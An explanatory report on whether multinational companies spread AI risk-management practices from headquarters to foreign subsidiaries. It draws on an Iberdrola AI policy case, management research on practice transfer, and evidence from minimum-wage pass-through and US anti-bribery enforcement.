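# Do multinational companies carry AI safety practices across borders?

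## What does it mean for an AI safety practice to travel inside a company?

A multinational company is a group of legally separate companies, in two or more countries, under common control. The parent company can set rules for the whole group, and some of those rules go further than local law. Multinationals have set such rules for decades on bribery, pollution, factory safety and personal data, and many now set them on artificial intelligence. Most countries have no general law on AI, while companies almost everywhere use it, so a head office's policy may be the first AI rules a foreign office receives. It is less clear whether these policies change what staff abroad do, and whether they arrive sooner than a national law would.

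An AI safety practice, or *AI risk-management practice*, is a routine for finding, testing for, limiting or reporting harm from AI systems. The term covers both a bank's check that its credit model treats women fairly and a laboratory's test of whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

### A Spanish policy in Scotland

Iberdrola is a Spanish electricity group with companies in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Its board approved an AI policy in May 2022 and last amended it in December 2025. Iberdrola's *Policy on the Responsible Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) mostly sets aims. The company "shall endeavour" to avoid bias, protect data and let people know when they are dealing with a machine. The one stricter rule is that the company is generally not to develop or use high-risk AI systems unless its IT division makes an exception.

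Suppose managers at ScottishPower Renewables, the group's British wind-power company, want software to rank job applicants. (This plan is invented, but the companies and the policy are real.) The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, classes such software as high-risk. Britain is outside the EU and has no equivalent law, though its rules on discrimination and data protection still apply. Do the managers need anyone's permission?

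Under its scope clause, the policy applies only to "the Company", meaning the Spanish parent. Its principles "must inform" the conduct and rules of the group's other companies, "in accordance with their autonomy". So the Scottish managers cannot ignore the policy, but they have a good deal of freedom in how they follow its principles. They might copy the restriction on high-risk systems into their own rules, write a weaker one, or keep the general aims and drop the restriction. The wording does not make clear which of these would be a breach.

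Avangrid, the group's US company, has an older and firmer text on its website. Its *Policy on the Responsible Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* "applies to all companies of the Group". ScottishPower Renewables' *Policy on Responsible Development and Use of AI Tools* has the newer, less firm clause. The published policies of two subsidiaries of one parent, neither in a country with a general national AI law, therefore differ on whether the parent's policy binds them, though the American copy may be out of date. Neither document is evidence of how staff in either place choose their software.

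### What ownership adds

The *parent* is the company that owns and directs the others in a group. A *subsidiary* is a legally separate company that a parent owns or controls. The parent's country is the *home country* and the subsidiary's is the *host country*. A *supplier* sells to the group and a *customer* buys from it, but neither is part of the group.

Ownership matters because it gives a parent company powers it can use without negotiating first. A parent with most of the voting shares can normally choose the subsidiary's directors and, through them, its managers. It can set budgets, influence promotions, send in auditors and run the computer systems the subsidiary uses. If a parent decides in March that a person must review every automated refusal of credit, it can instruct the subsidiary in April and tighten the rule in June.

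The *corporate route* is the spread of a practice from a parent company to its foreign units under the parent's authority. To get a supplier to adopt the same practice, the company has to negotiate. It needs a contract clause and a right to inspect, and it may have to pay more. If the supplier breaks the clause, the usual remedy is to claim damages or end the deal. The company has even less control over its customers. It can attach conditions to what it sells and cut off buyers who break them, but it often cannot see what happens after the sale, and buyers can go to a competitor.

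Under Iberdrola's policy, the limits on that authority depend on the type of company. If the group's holding company for a country is itself listed on a stock exchange, it may write its own AI rules, provided they are consistent with the parent's principles. For joint ventures and companies in which it merely holds a stake, Iberdrola undertakes only to "promote the alignment" of their rules with its own.

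Shared ownership also limits what a parent company can impose. According to Telenor's *Grameenphone Q1 2026 performance trend update* (2026), the Norwegian telecoms group owns 55.8% of Grameenphone, the largest operator in Bangladesh. That is enough to win ordinary votes, but other shareholders hold 44.2%, so Grameenphone's directors cannot run the company purely for Telenor's convenience. Owners also sell subsidiaries. Ranking Digital Rights' *Telecommunications companies*, an assessment by a group that scores companies on their respect for users' rights, records that by early 2026 Telenor had sold its Pakistani company and most of its Thai holding, leaving Grameenphone as its only majority-owned operator in Asia. A practice that depends only on the owner's orders can end when the owner sells, unless local managers have come to want it.

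### Built-in practices, local practices and principles

AI practices differ in who has to act before they reach a foreign office, and that difference largely decides how well they travel.

*Built-in practices* are those that engineers put into a model or platform centrally, such as the choice of training data, tests before release, and limits on what a system will answer or who may use it. When engineers in Oslo remove a risky feature from a shared system, it also disappears in Dhaka, and nobody there has to agree or even know. This is most obvious at *frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, but it happens in ordinary firms too. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Stanford University and the luxury-goods company LVMH, studied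 a multinational group with more than 50 largely independent business units. Group-level staff had helped to develop more than half of the AI systems in use across the units, so any safeguards they built into those systems reached the units that used them.

Central engineering has its own weakness, because the engineers are far from the people who use their tools. A chatbot that passes its tests in English and Norwegian may still give dangerous advice in Bengali, and an office that finds the approved tool too restrictive can quietly use another.

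*Local practices* are the ones that staff in the foreign unit must carry out themselves. These staff list the AI systems in use, write the impact assessment (a study of whom a system could harm and how), review the systems' decisions, and report incidents. Head office can order this work but cannot do it remotely, because only local staff know, for example, that the sales team started using a new tool last month. The work takes up local staff time, and head office mostly sees the resulting paperwork.

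Under Iberdrola's policy, the parent's IT division is to prepare the procedures for proper use in coordination with its counterparts in the country companies, and the policy's force abroad will depend heavily on them. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has issued voluntary guidance for multinationals that goes into similar detail. It recommends that companies set thresholds for how severe and how likely a harm must be before they respond in a given way, and publish their risk policies in local languages where relevant.

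A company can sometimes turn a local practice into a built-in one. For example, if its software cannot send a credit refusal until a named employee has opened the file, human review no longer depends on anyone remembering to do it. The practice is only partly built in, because the employee can still click through without reading.

*Statements of principles* are the easiest to send abroad, since a company only has to translate them and publish them online. Telenor has six, including human rights, fairness and human oversight. It intends all six to guide the use of AI "in a consistent way across our companies", and describes them as a starting point from which it derives internal guidelines and more detailed playbooks for particular technologies.

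A company can have AI principles but lack the local practice that would give them effect. World Benchmarking Alliance (2024), a non-profit body that rates large companies, recorded which firms had AI principles and what they did with them. The first three companies in its alphabetical table, Acer, Adobe and Akamai, all had their principles in a standalone document. Only Adobe had a committee to oversee ethical AI and described how it put the principles into operation. None of the three carried out human rights impact assessments of its AI. These companies illustrate the gap between principles and practice, but they are not a representative sample.

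Two published frameworks are meant to bridge that gap. The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size and sector. It is organised under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and NIST is now revising it. IEC (2023), one of the two publishers of ISO/IEC 42001, describes it as the first management-system standard for AI. It contains requirements for setting up, running and improving a company's procedures. An auditor can certify that the procedures meet those requirements, but this doesn't certify that the company's AI is safe.

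Neither NIST's framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 is well suited to a group of separate companies. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues note that NIST's framework offers little help in assigning responsibility across organisational boundaries, and that highly decentralised groups may be unable to implement ISO/IEC 42001.

### Other ways for the same practice to arrive

A foreign office can adopt an AI practice for reasons unrelated to its parent company. The most direct reason is national law, which every company in the host country has to follow, whoever owns it. The IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2025), a series from an association of privacy and AI-governance professionals, covers eleven jurisdictions and describes many of them as "staking their own path". Some legislators also use *extraterritorial law*, which applies to conduct outside the state that made it. The IAPP's *Global AI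 Law and Policy Tracker* lists an Argentine bill of August 2025 on personal data in AI systems that would cover developers and users of AI wherever the operator is located.

Another route is the *Brussels effect*, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU when companies choose to follow them elsewhere or foreign governments copy them. From outside, it can look the same as the corporate route, since in both cases an office in a country without an AI law ends up following a rule from abroad. But the Brussels effect comes from the pull of the EU market, while the corporate route relies on a parent's authority. The two can also work in sequence, when a parent adopts an EU rule for its own reasons and then orders its subsidiaries to follow it.

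Contracts are the remaining route. A large customer may require an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before it buys, and an AI supplier may forbid certain uses in its terms of service.

In practice, these influences overlap. Grameenphone has set up what it calls a sovereign AI factory with the American companies NVIDIA and Cisco. The Business Standard's *GP taps AI for smarter services, greener operations* reports that the facility sits in Grameenphone's own data centre and complies with local data-privacy regulations. If its engineers refuse to feed some kind of customer record into a model, the reason might be Bangladeshi law, a supplier's terms, Telenor's principles or their own judgment.

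### A two-part test

An AI safety practice has travelled inside a company when the parent's authority leads a foreign unit to do something it would not otherwise have done, and that action reduces risk.

The first condition rules out much of what companies offer as evidence. Niranjan Srinivasan, Grameenphone's chief information officer, told The Business Standard that AI should be "verifiable, transparent, and fair". Transparency and fairness are both among Telenor's principles. But the newspaper's report, which also quotes Telenor's head of AI, does not mention those principles, and many information officers at companies without a Norwegian parent would say the same. Better evidence would be a change that can be traced to the parent, such as Grameenphone altering the product recommendations in its customer app after a fairness check that Telenor required. Researchers can't observe the same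 subsidiary without its parent, so they have to compare it with locally owned firms in the same trade, with the same firm before a foreign buyer took it over, or with sister companies whose host countries have different laws.

The second condition is needed because a practice can change what staff do without improving safety. Staff may fill in an impact assessment for appearance, without believing in its value, and then deploy the system exactly as planned, which management scholars call *ceremonial adoption*. A practice can also reduce safety. If a parent company bans a chatbot and employees move their work to personal accounts on their own phones, the ban has changed behaviour but made customer data less safe. Built-in practices meet the first condition almost automatically but can still fail the second, as with the chatbot that nobody tested in Bengali.

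Because risk is hard to measure, researchers can often show that a practice changed behaviour but not that it made anyone safer. Such a finding meets half the test. It is useful, but weaker than it looks when the practice is mostly paperwork.

The test also determines which date to use when comparing the speed of the corporate route with that of national law. For the corporate route, it is the date when people in the foreign unit begin to act differently, which may be long after a board approves a policy. In the group that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues studied in 2024, a charter on responsible AI already formally applied to all the business units while head office was still developing ways to check compliance. For a law, the date should likewise be when companies change what they do, rather than when parliament votes.

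## How does a headquarters get foreign subsidiaries to follow its rules?

A company gets foreign staff to follow its board's decisions through a *compliance programme*, which consists of policies, training, reporting lines, audits and penalties. In an invented example, a European bank has a subsidiary in a country that has no law on automated lending. The parent decides that software may not refuse anyone a loan until an employee has reviewed the case and had a real chance to reverse the decision.

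### From the boardroom to the loan desk

The rule starts as a group policy, and much depends on its wording. The scope clause determines which companies must follow the policy, and Iberdrola's two versions show how a small change to that clause can turn an order into something closer to advice. Definitions matter as much. If the bank's policy covers only "refusals", a branch can comply while its software offers risky applicants a loan at a rate nobody would accept.

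Staff at the subsidiary have to turn the policy into a local procedure that states who reviews the refusals, how many days they have, what they look at and where they record the result. Head office can't do this well from a distance, so local managers decide the details, and they may choose whatever changes their current practice least. They can also leave the draft unfinished for a year.

Someone must be responsible for the procedure, usually a named compliance or risk officer, and the weak point is that officer's reporting line. If the local chief executive sets the officer's pay, reporting the lending department to head office can hurt the officer's career, but if the officer answers only to head office, colleagues may stop sharing information. In a small subsidiary, the same person may also be the lawyer and the data-protection officer.

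Training comes next, and it competes with ordinary work. In *Stickiness and the adaptation of organizational practices in cross-border knowledge transfers*, Jensen and Szulanski (2004) surveyed 122 transfers of practices inside companies. They asked whether the receiving unit had failed to free staff for training, whether it had to train replacements in a hurry because trained people had left, and whether support teams had disbanded because their members had more pressing tasks. All of these problems could occur at the bank within a few months.

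Even well-trained staff who agree with a rule can fail to carry it out because they don't notice which old habits stand in its way. Gondo and Amis (2013), in *Variations in practice adoption*, call this unintentional decoupling. One of their examples comes from a study of sixteen hospitals that introduced a new technology for heart surgery. The less successful teams kept their old pattern of who could speak to whom in the operating room, though the new method depended on changing it. Similarly, a junior clerk at the bank might know the review procedure perfectly but fail to carry it out because she has never contradicted the credit department.

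The parent can build part of the rule into shared software that blocks a refusal until someone has opened the applicant's file. The software also logs reviews, so head office can see if one reviewer cleared 300 files in an hour. But the control covers only decisions made in the shared system. A subsidiary bought last year may still run its old software, and a branch manager in a hurry can score applicants in a spreadsheet.

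Internal auditors, who work for the group and not for the managers they examine, check whether staff follow the procedure. They can easily see whether each refusal has a signed form, but it is much harder to tell whether the reviewer thought about the case. An auditor who finds 500 forms for 500 refusals may report full compliance even if the office has never reversed a refusal.

Audits cover past conduct and may come years apart, so the group also needs *escalation*, a way for staff to take a current problem past their own manager. Suppose a reviewer notices that the software refuses nearly everyone from one district. She has to reach somebody with the authority to switch the model off, who may be an engineer in another country. Escalation fails if she has to go through the manager who chose the software, if nobody answers, or if she expects retaliation.

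Finally, head office can penalize local managers by cutting a bonus, blocking a promotion or dismissing the subsidiary's chief executive. But if the same bonus rewards the number of loans processed, a manager may earn more by rushing the reviews than they lose from the penalty. Parents can be slow to punish the head of their most profitable subsidiary, and punishing managers harshly when they report their own faults teaches others to hide theirs. Close control may also make it easier to hold the parent liable for what the subsidiary does.

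A rule reaches a subsidiary through five steps: the policy, the procedure, the officer, the training and the software. If each step worked in nine out of ten subsidiaries and failures were independent, the rule would arrive intact in about 59% of them (0.9⁵). In practice failures probably cluster, since an overworked officer will also organise poor training, and that would raise the figure. Audit, escalation and penalties are meant to fix some of the remaining failures. Because failures compound across steps, it is appealing to build a safeguard in centrally, where it can skip most of them.

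### When has a practice arrived?

In Kostova's (1999) theoretical paper, *Transnational transfer of strategic organizational practices*, a transfer succeeds to the degree that the practice becomes institutionalised in the receiving unit, which means that staff come to take it for granted. The paper distinguishes *implementation*, how far the unit follows the formal rules, from *internalisation*, how far its employees see value in the practice and treat it as their own. Head office may well count a rule as delivered once the subsidiary reports that it is in place, but that report doesn't separate implementation from internalisation.

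Three kinds of factors affect whether a subsidiary adopts a parent company's practice. Some come from the host country, whose laws and customs may support the practice or work against it. Others come from the organisation, because a practice can suit one unit's culture and conflict with another's. The rest concern individuals and their relations with the parent. Managers who doubt the parent's motives may adopt only the parts they expect staff to accept, or report progress that hasn't happened.

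Built-in AI safety practices mostly don't need to be internalised, but the loan review does, because its whole value lies in a judgment that no log can record. A reviewer who thinks the rule is pointless will open every file and satisfy the software and the auditor without catching any mistakes.

### One practice in 104 places

*Adoption of an organizational practice by subsidiaries of multinational corporations* (Kostova and Roth, 2002) tested these ideas inside a single multinational. It followed one practice across 104 subsidiary locations in ten countries, with data from 534 managers and 3,238 other employees. Because the company and the practice were the same throughout, differences between locations must come from the places, the people or their relations with the parent.

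The model has two groups of explanatory factors. The first is the host country's *institutional profile*, meaning the laws, shared knowledge and social norms that bear on the practice in question. For example, a country can have a favourable profile for quality control and a poor one for whistleblowing. The second is the unit's relationship with its parent, which has three parts. A unit is *dependent* if it needs the parent's money, technology or other resources. It *trusts* the parent if its people expect the parent to act fairly and competently, and *identifies* with the parent if they feel they belong to the same organisation.

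The data generally supported the model, so both the country and the subsidiary's relationship with its parent helped to explain how the practice fared. Kostova and Roth also set out the conditions for ceremonial adoption, in which a subsidiary implements a practice without fully believing in its value. For example, a subsidiary might depend heavily on its parent but not trust it, and work in a country where the practice makes little sense to people. It can't risk refusing the practice, but it has little reason to believe in it.

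This result is troubling for AI rules because a parent's power to demand a practice can also lead subsidiaries to adopt it in form only. The evidence comes from one company and relies on reports from its employees, who may overstate how faithfully they follow a rule. It is still stronger than a survey of managers alone because it includes ordinary staff.

### Answering to two sides

A subsidiary belongs to both a corporate group and a host country, which can expect different things of it. Management scholars call this position *institutional duality*. In an example from outside AI, *Practice transfer in organizations* (Fortwengel, 2017) studied two German multinationals, given the pseudonyms AutoCorp and EnergyCorp, that took apprenticeships to their operations in the United States. German manufacturers train young people through apprenticeships, and outside bodies coordinate and certify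 the training. American firms tend to hire workers with little skill and train them on the job, and the United States largely lacked such bodies. The parent companies therefore expected their American units to run apprenticeships in a labour market where few people were familiar with them.

AutoCorp ran its programme alone, through its own hierarchy. This kept the programme close to what the company wanted, but winning outside support was difficult and expensive. EnergyCorp worked with other organisations in a network, which made local support easier to get but forced it to compromise on its own needs. Both companies succeeded, and they were chosen for the study partly because their success was surprising. Two cases chosen this way can show how such a transfer works, but not how often one fails.

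The invented bank could have the same kind of problem. If the parent wants every subsidiary to test its lending model for ethnic bias, it needs data on customers' ethnicity, and in some countries collecting that data would break the law or offend customers. The local managers might run a token test on made-up categories and send the results to head office. Fushimi (2024), in *Ceremonial implementation at overseas locations*, notes that earlier research on duality treats this kind of token compliance as protection for the subsidiary, which can appear to obey its parent while still operating as people locally expect.

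### Copy the practice or adapt it?

A headquarters can respond to duality by letting each subsidiary adapt the practice, but Jensen and Szulanski found that the more a unit adapted a practice during the transfer, the more difficult the transfer became. They had expected adaptation to make transfers smoother. Most scholars had recommended some adaptation, and more of it the further apart the two countries' institutions were. The practices in Jensen and Szulanski's sample included software-development procedures, drawing standards and a method of cost accounting.

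A likely reason is that a unit that changes a practice before mastering it has no working version to compare against, so when something goes wrong, nobody can tell whether the original practice or the change is at fault. If that's right, the bank's subsidiary should run the review exactly as head office does for some months before changing it.

But the finding is weaker than it sounds. The questionnaire measured adaptation partly by asking whether the unit had made unnecessary changes, had gone against experts' advice, or had been forced into changes that nobody foresaw. These answers describe transfers that were already going badly, so some of the link may exist because difficulty led to adaptation. Jensen and Szulanski also studied the transfers early in a stage that usually lasts one and a half to two years, so their data can't show whether the adapted versions eventually worked better,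 which is what most advocates of adaptation care about.

Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010), in *Made to Fit*, argue that few practices, if any, spread unchanged, and offer a theory of how they change. The paper has no data of its own, but it usefully distinguishes *fidelity*, how closely the local version resembles the earlier one, from *extensiveness*, roughly how fully the unit carries it out. The bank's subsidiary might review refusals just as head office intended, but only for large loans, which would be high fidelity and low extensiveness. Or it might review every refusal but give the job to the salesperson who wants to close the file. The second version is probably more dangerous, even though it looks more complete on paper.

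They expect units to adapt a practice where it fits badly, and they name technical, cultural and political forms of misfit. At the bank, old software that cannot hold back a letter would be a technical misfit, the only kind that new software solves. A culture in which juniors don't overrule seniors would be a cultural misfit, which is harder to fix and won't show up in a project plan. A political misfit arises when somebody, such as a sales director with a monthly target, would lose money or influence because of the review.

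A parent can avoid an all-or-nothing choice by deciding in advance which parts of a practice may vary. *How are practices made to vary?* (Ansari, Reinecke and Spaan, 2014) describes an aerospace multinational that made some elements of a practice mandatory, left others to local discretion and certified the level each unit reached. For the loan review, the parent might require that the reviewer have the power to reverse the decision and gain nothing from letting it stand, but let the form, the language and the reviewer's job title differ by country.

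It is not always clear which rules belong in the mandatory core. If head office requires a flawed test, such as one that misses dangerous answers in Bengali, exact copying spreads the flaw to every country.

### The manager who receives the order

Recent work has moved from the subsidiary to the individual managers who have to make a practice work. *Practice adoption in MNCS* (Kunisch, Leicht-Deobald and colleagues, 2026) studied a group based in Switzerland with about 14,000 employees and subsidiaries in six European countries. Head office had required 24 practices, including a financial-reporting procedure and a customer-management system. In spring 2013 the researchers surveyed the 159 managers responsible for these practices, and 130 replied. Using scales from Kostova and Roth, they measured implementation (how far managers followed a practice) and internalisation (how far they believed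 in it). The two scores had a correlation of 0.41, where 1 would mean they always moved together, so many managers followed a practice more than they believed in it, or the other way round.

Managers who reported one standard deviation more written rules and strict enforcement also reported 0.28 of a standard deviation more implementation and 0.20 more internalisation. Kunisch and colleagues also measured softer methods by counting how many of four ties each manager had to head office: a mentor there, more than a year of working there, visits at least monthly, and corporate training. This count had no clear link with either outcome, although close ties did seem to help confident managers come to believe in a practice.

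The manager's personality mattered about as much as the rules. Managers who scored high for self-confidence, emotional stability and a sense of control over events implemented more. The gap was wide where head office had few written rules and narrower where it had many, which suggests that firm procedures can partly make up for a weak local manager. The evidence for this narrowing falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

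The company had sorted its practices into those that met basic needs of governance, control and reporting and those meant to create savings or synergies. On average, managers adopted the two groups about equally well. This is relevant to AI because AI risk rules would mostly fall into the governance group, which one might expect managers to resent as bureaucracy. Which of the 24 practices a manager had received accounted for only about 2% of the variation in implementation, while the country subsidiary accounted for 27%. Six subsidiaries are too few to show why some implemented the practices better than others.

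All of this evidence comes from one firm, whose subsidiaries were within two hours' travel of head office, and the managers rated their own work. They reported the rules and the results at the same time, so a manager who took a practice seriously may simply have noticed more rules about it. People at head office also rated the strictness of the same rules, but the correlation between their ratings and the managers' was only 0.19. Kunisch and colleagues take this as support for their measure because the correlation is statistically significant, but it also suggests that head office and its foreign managers had rather different ideas of how tightly head office was in control.

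## What happened when wage, bribery and environmental rules reached foreign operations?

Researchers have used payroll data, share prices and the length of pre-takeover checks to see what companies did abroad after a rule at home changed or began to constrain them. These measures do not depend on managers' reports about their own work. The best-measured cases concern minimum wages, bribery and pollution.

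### Minimum wages

A minimum-wage law applies only inside the territory that passed it. If a European country raises its minimum wage, the guards at a European company's office in Nairobi gain no legal right to a raise. In *Across-Country Wage Compression in Multinationals* (2025; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2026), Hjort, Li and Sarsons asked whether workers like these get one anyway.

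The study used pay data that a consulting company collected between 2000 and 2015 from 1,215 multinational employers with 6,225 foreign establishments in 174 cities. Most of the employers were private firms, but a sizeable minority were public bodies and large charities. The company sorted jobs into 309 standard occupations, so a driver's pay in one country could be compared with a driver's pay in another. The data cover local staff, not expatriates.

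For 80 of the employers, the researchers could compare pay for the same job in the same year at headquarters and abroad. Foreign workers earned on average 89% of the headquarters wage, and 78% where the foreign country was poorer than the home country. A gap this small doesn't prove that headquarters sets the pay, because a company with advanced equipment might need better workers everywhere and pay them accordingly.

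Minimum-wage rises helped to separate these explanations, because governments impose them on companies. Suppose two multinationals employ guards in Nairobi, and only one has its headquarters in a country that has just raised its minimum wage. Both hire from the same labour market, so if their guards' pay diverges that year, the likely cause is at headquarters. Hjort and colleagues made this comparison across many cities. Pay in low-skill jobs jumped by about $700 a year, or 6.5%, at offices whose headquarters were in a country or US state that had raised its minimum wage, and most of the gain remained three years later. Pay at these offices had already been growing slightly faster, but not by enough to explain the jump.

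A simpler calculation, using every minimum-wage rise and the whole sample, gave an average increase of only 0.7%. The estimates differ mainly because the 6.5% comes from an event study of rises with no other rise in the year before or after, while the 0.7% includes the small annual adjustments that many governments make. The event study's comparison group also included only offices whose home country had no rise during the period. The simpler calculation used any office whose home country had no rise that year. Some of those offices may still have been adjusting to a rise from the year before, which would shrink the measured gap. Rises of above-median size had about twice the average effect.

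Gaps in the data may also matter. For 44 of the multinationals, the researchers had Brazilian government payroll records, which are more complete and precise than the consultancy's figures. With these records, the event study found an increase of about 8.5%, and the simpler calculation gave a similar figure. But the companies in the Brazilian event study had headquarters in only six places, so the result may not hold elsewhere. For an ordinary rise in an ordinary year, 0.7% is the safer estimate.

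A minimum-wage rise increased low-skill pay by about 3% at headquarters and by 0.7% in the same jobs abroad. This is a pass-through of roughly 0.2, so a 1% raise at headquarters brings a raise of about 0.2% abroad. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.16). If there were no pass-through, chance alone would still produce a result at least this far from zero about one time in six.

The imprecision comes largely from missing data. Headquarters wages were available for only about a tenth of the employers, so the researchers measured the 3% on a small group and assumed that other headquarters responded in the same way. Any error in the 3% carries over into the ratio. When they counted only the larger rises, the estimate grew and became statistically significant. They also checked the result using exchange rates. When the home currency gained 10% against the dollar, headquarters pay rose by about 6%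 in dollar terms and foreign pay by 0.8%, a pass-through of 0.14.

The effect ran in one direction, since pay at headquarters and at the company's offices in other countries did not change when a host country raised its minimum wage. The raises abroad do not seem to come from companies shifting work there, because they arrived in the same year as the headquarters country's new minimum wage and employment in the Brazilian offices barely changed. Hjort and colleagues conclude that the most likely explanation is a company-wide procedure that ties foreign pay to headquarters pay, but they inferred this by ruling out alternatives and did not observe the procedures.

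These raises meet the first condition for a practice having spread within a company, but pay is about the easiest thing for a parent company to extend abroad, because it is set in a payroll system and nobody in the foreign office has to exercise judgment or believe in it. Even so, foreign offices received only about a fifth of the raise. They received a larger share when the two countries were near each other or shared a language, a religion or a trade agreement, which fits the finding that a host country's institutions affect how well foreign offices adopt a practice. The employers in the sample were unusually large and chose which offices to report, so smaller multinationals may pass on less.

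### A bribery law that prosecutors rarely used

A government can also regulate what its companies do abroad. In 1977 the US Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which made it a crime to bribe foreign officials to win business. The Act covers American companies, foreign companies with shares listed in the United States, and anyone who takes part in a bribe while on US territory. It also requires listed companies to keep accurate books and maintain internal controls that can catch improper payments.

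The United States rarely enforced the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for nearly three decades. *Policeman for the World* (Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, 2020) counts 53 successful prosecutions from 1977 to 2004, about two a year, and almost none were against non-US companies. In the next 15 years there were more than 300, or about 20 a year, and over a third were against non-US companies.

The delay had political causes. Until the 1990s, most rich countries let their companies bribe officials abroad, and some made the bribes tax-deductible (Crippa 2022, *State Sovereignty and Multinational Crime*, doctoral thesis). American governments feared that enforcing the Act would handicap their own firms. Prosecutors also had little hope of getting evidence from countries that did not regard the conduct as a crime. In 1997 the members of the OECD signed the Anti-Bribery Convention, which obliged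 them to make foreign bribery a crime and to help one another investigate it. Christensen and colleagues give other reasons why enforcement increased, including closer cooperation after the attacks of September 2001 and the spread of deferred prosecution agreements, under which a company avoids trial if it pays, cooperates and reforms.

The accounting provisions made prosecution easier because the government can prove a civil violation without showing that anyone intended to bribe. Since 2005, they have supported more successful cases against listed companies than the ban on bribery. A parent company can therefore be held liable for a poor compliance programme. If a foreign subsidiary disguises a payment as a consulting fee, the parent may have to answer for both the false entry and the weak controls that allowed it.

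### More checking and less investment

Christensen and colleagues compared companies covered by the FCPA with companies outside it, before and after prosecutions rose in the mid-2000s. After the rise, covered companies began to check more carefully before buying businesses in countries with a high risk of corruption. Their *due diligence*, the period in which a buyer investigates a company before taking it over, grew by 34%, or about 43 days, relative to buyers the Act did not cover, which implies that a typical investigation had taken about four months.

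Companies that already operated in high-risk countries also seem to have tightened their internal controls. The share reporting weaknesses in those controls fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to companies without such operations, and the share that had to correct their accounts because of clerical errors fell by 0.6 points. At least some of the improvement was probably real, because companies that had only become less candid about their weaknesses would have had no reason to make fewer clerical errors.

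None of these measures counts bribes, and Crippa cites conflicting research on bribery itself. One experiment found that companies covered by the Anti-Bribery Convention became less inclined to bribe, while another study suggests that some covered companies bribe through partners that the rules do not cover.

The same companies also invested less. Christensen and colleagues studied firms from rich countries other than the United States. Those that US prosecutors could reach, because they had a US listing or US business, cut their capital spending in high-risk countries by about 16% more than firms beyond prosecutors' reach. Firms whose structure made good controls hard to maintain cut theirs by 26% more than firms with low control risk. Investment from OECD countries into high-risk countries fell overall, and investors from elsewhere did not make up the difference.

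Crippa found a more mixed pattern in the investment decisions of 3,871 large multinationals between 2006 and 2011. Firms from countries in the Convention were up to 31% more likely than similar firms from other countries to invest in moderately corrupt countries, such as Brazil, China, Indonesia and Mexico, but up to 58% less likely to invest in the most corrupt countries, such as Egypt, Nigeria and Russia.

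Crippa argues that a strict home law can help a company negotiate. A manager who would face prison at home can credibly refuse to pay a bribe, and an official who still wants the factory may give in. Where corruption is extreme, officials keep demanding the bribe and the company goes elsewhere. This is a plausible explanation of the results, but Crippa had data on where companies invested, not on what their managers told officials.

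The two studies conflict less than they appear to because they measure different things. Christensen and colleagues followed spending as enforcement increased, while Crippa compared companies from countries that had and had not joined a treaty. Both found that companies under stricter rules avoid the most corrupt places. Crippa also found that a home country's rule can still apply to a company's investment abroad, and can even make that investment easier, if the host country is not too hostile to the rule.

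### Ownership exposes a parent to prosecutors but not to investors

Owning a subsidiary also exposes the parent company to the host country's authorities. Crippa collected cases of 402 non-US companies that some country's authorities had accused of bribery between 1997 and 2021. The probability of a US investigation was about 0.33 for companies with no investment in the United States and about 0.30 higher for those with at least one. Companies with American investments were also about 20 percentage points more likely to offer to cooperate with the US authorities, perhaps because they had more to lose there.

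Investors reacted much less to suspected violations by subsidiaries than by parent companies. Crippa studied 264 occasions when news broke of a possible FCPA violation, and estimated how the company's shares would have moved without the news. In about half the cases, the suspect was the parent company. The median parent in these cases lost about $132 million of market value within two days, and the loss reached roughly $516 million after about 20 days. When the suspect was a subsidiary, Crippa detected no significant loss for the parent, whether it owned all or only a majority of the subsidiary.

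Such scandals may still cost parents something, since there were only about 120 of them and ordinary share price movements could easily hide a modest loss. But if the pattern is right, a board that worries mainly about its share price has less reason to police its subsidiaries than its head office, and most of the pressure to police them has to come from the law.

A parent company's control over a foreign subsidiary can fall short even when bribery laws are actively enforced. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026) describes a recent case. According to the US Department of Justice, the Indian subsidiary of the American insurer Liberty Mutual paid officials at six state-owned banks about $1.47 million between 2017 and 2022 to steer customers towards its policies. Liberty Mutual eventually reported the scheme and gave up $4.7 million in profits, and the department did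 not prosecute.

The other case involved shared ownership. In 2015 the telecoms group Millicom told the Department of Justice about bribes at TIGO Guatemala, a mobile operator in which it then held 55%. Despite its majority stake, Millicom lacked the operational control to obtain the relevant information or fix the problem. Prosecutors closed the case in 2018 but reopened it two years later on the basis of evidence they had obtained themselves. In November 2025 TIGO Guatemala agreed to pay $118.2 million. Telenor holds a stake of almost the same size in Grameenphone. What a parent can do with such a stake depends on the shareholders' agreement as well as the percentage.

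### The enforcement pause of 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to stop opening cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) while it reviewed its policy, saying the Act put American companies at a disadvantage. Because the statute itself did not change, the order created a rare chance to see how much the Act's effect had depended on the threat of prosecution.

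*Making Bribery Profitable Again?* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2025) examines how share prices responded to the February 2025 executive order pausing enforcement of the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. It covers 261 companies that the authorities had previously investigated or penalised under the Act, and uses the shares of large companies with no such history to predict how each company's shares would otherwise have moved. On the day of the order, the 261 companies' shares beat the prediction by 0.69 percentage points on average, worth about $160 million per company and $39 billion in total. For the 12 companies with an investigation still open, the gain reached 4.2 points by the end of the week.

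Crippa and colleagues then ran the same test on 236 companies that resembled the past targets in size, industry and foreign reach but had never faced an FCPA case. These companies saw no unusual gains from the order. If investors had simply welcomed less paperwork for business abroad, both groups should have gained. The researchers infer that investors were pricing in a lower chance of punishment for firms at risk of bribing.

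Some of the gain may have had a less troubling source. Companies that settle FCPA cases often have to report to the government on their compliance for years afterwards, a requirement the matched companies did not face. Investors may have expected the government to lift this requirement, and Gibson Dunn reports that many companies that had settled under President Biden were released early. In any case, a share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, not whether its subsidiaries went on to bribe anyone.

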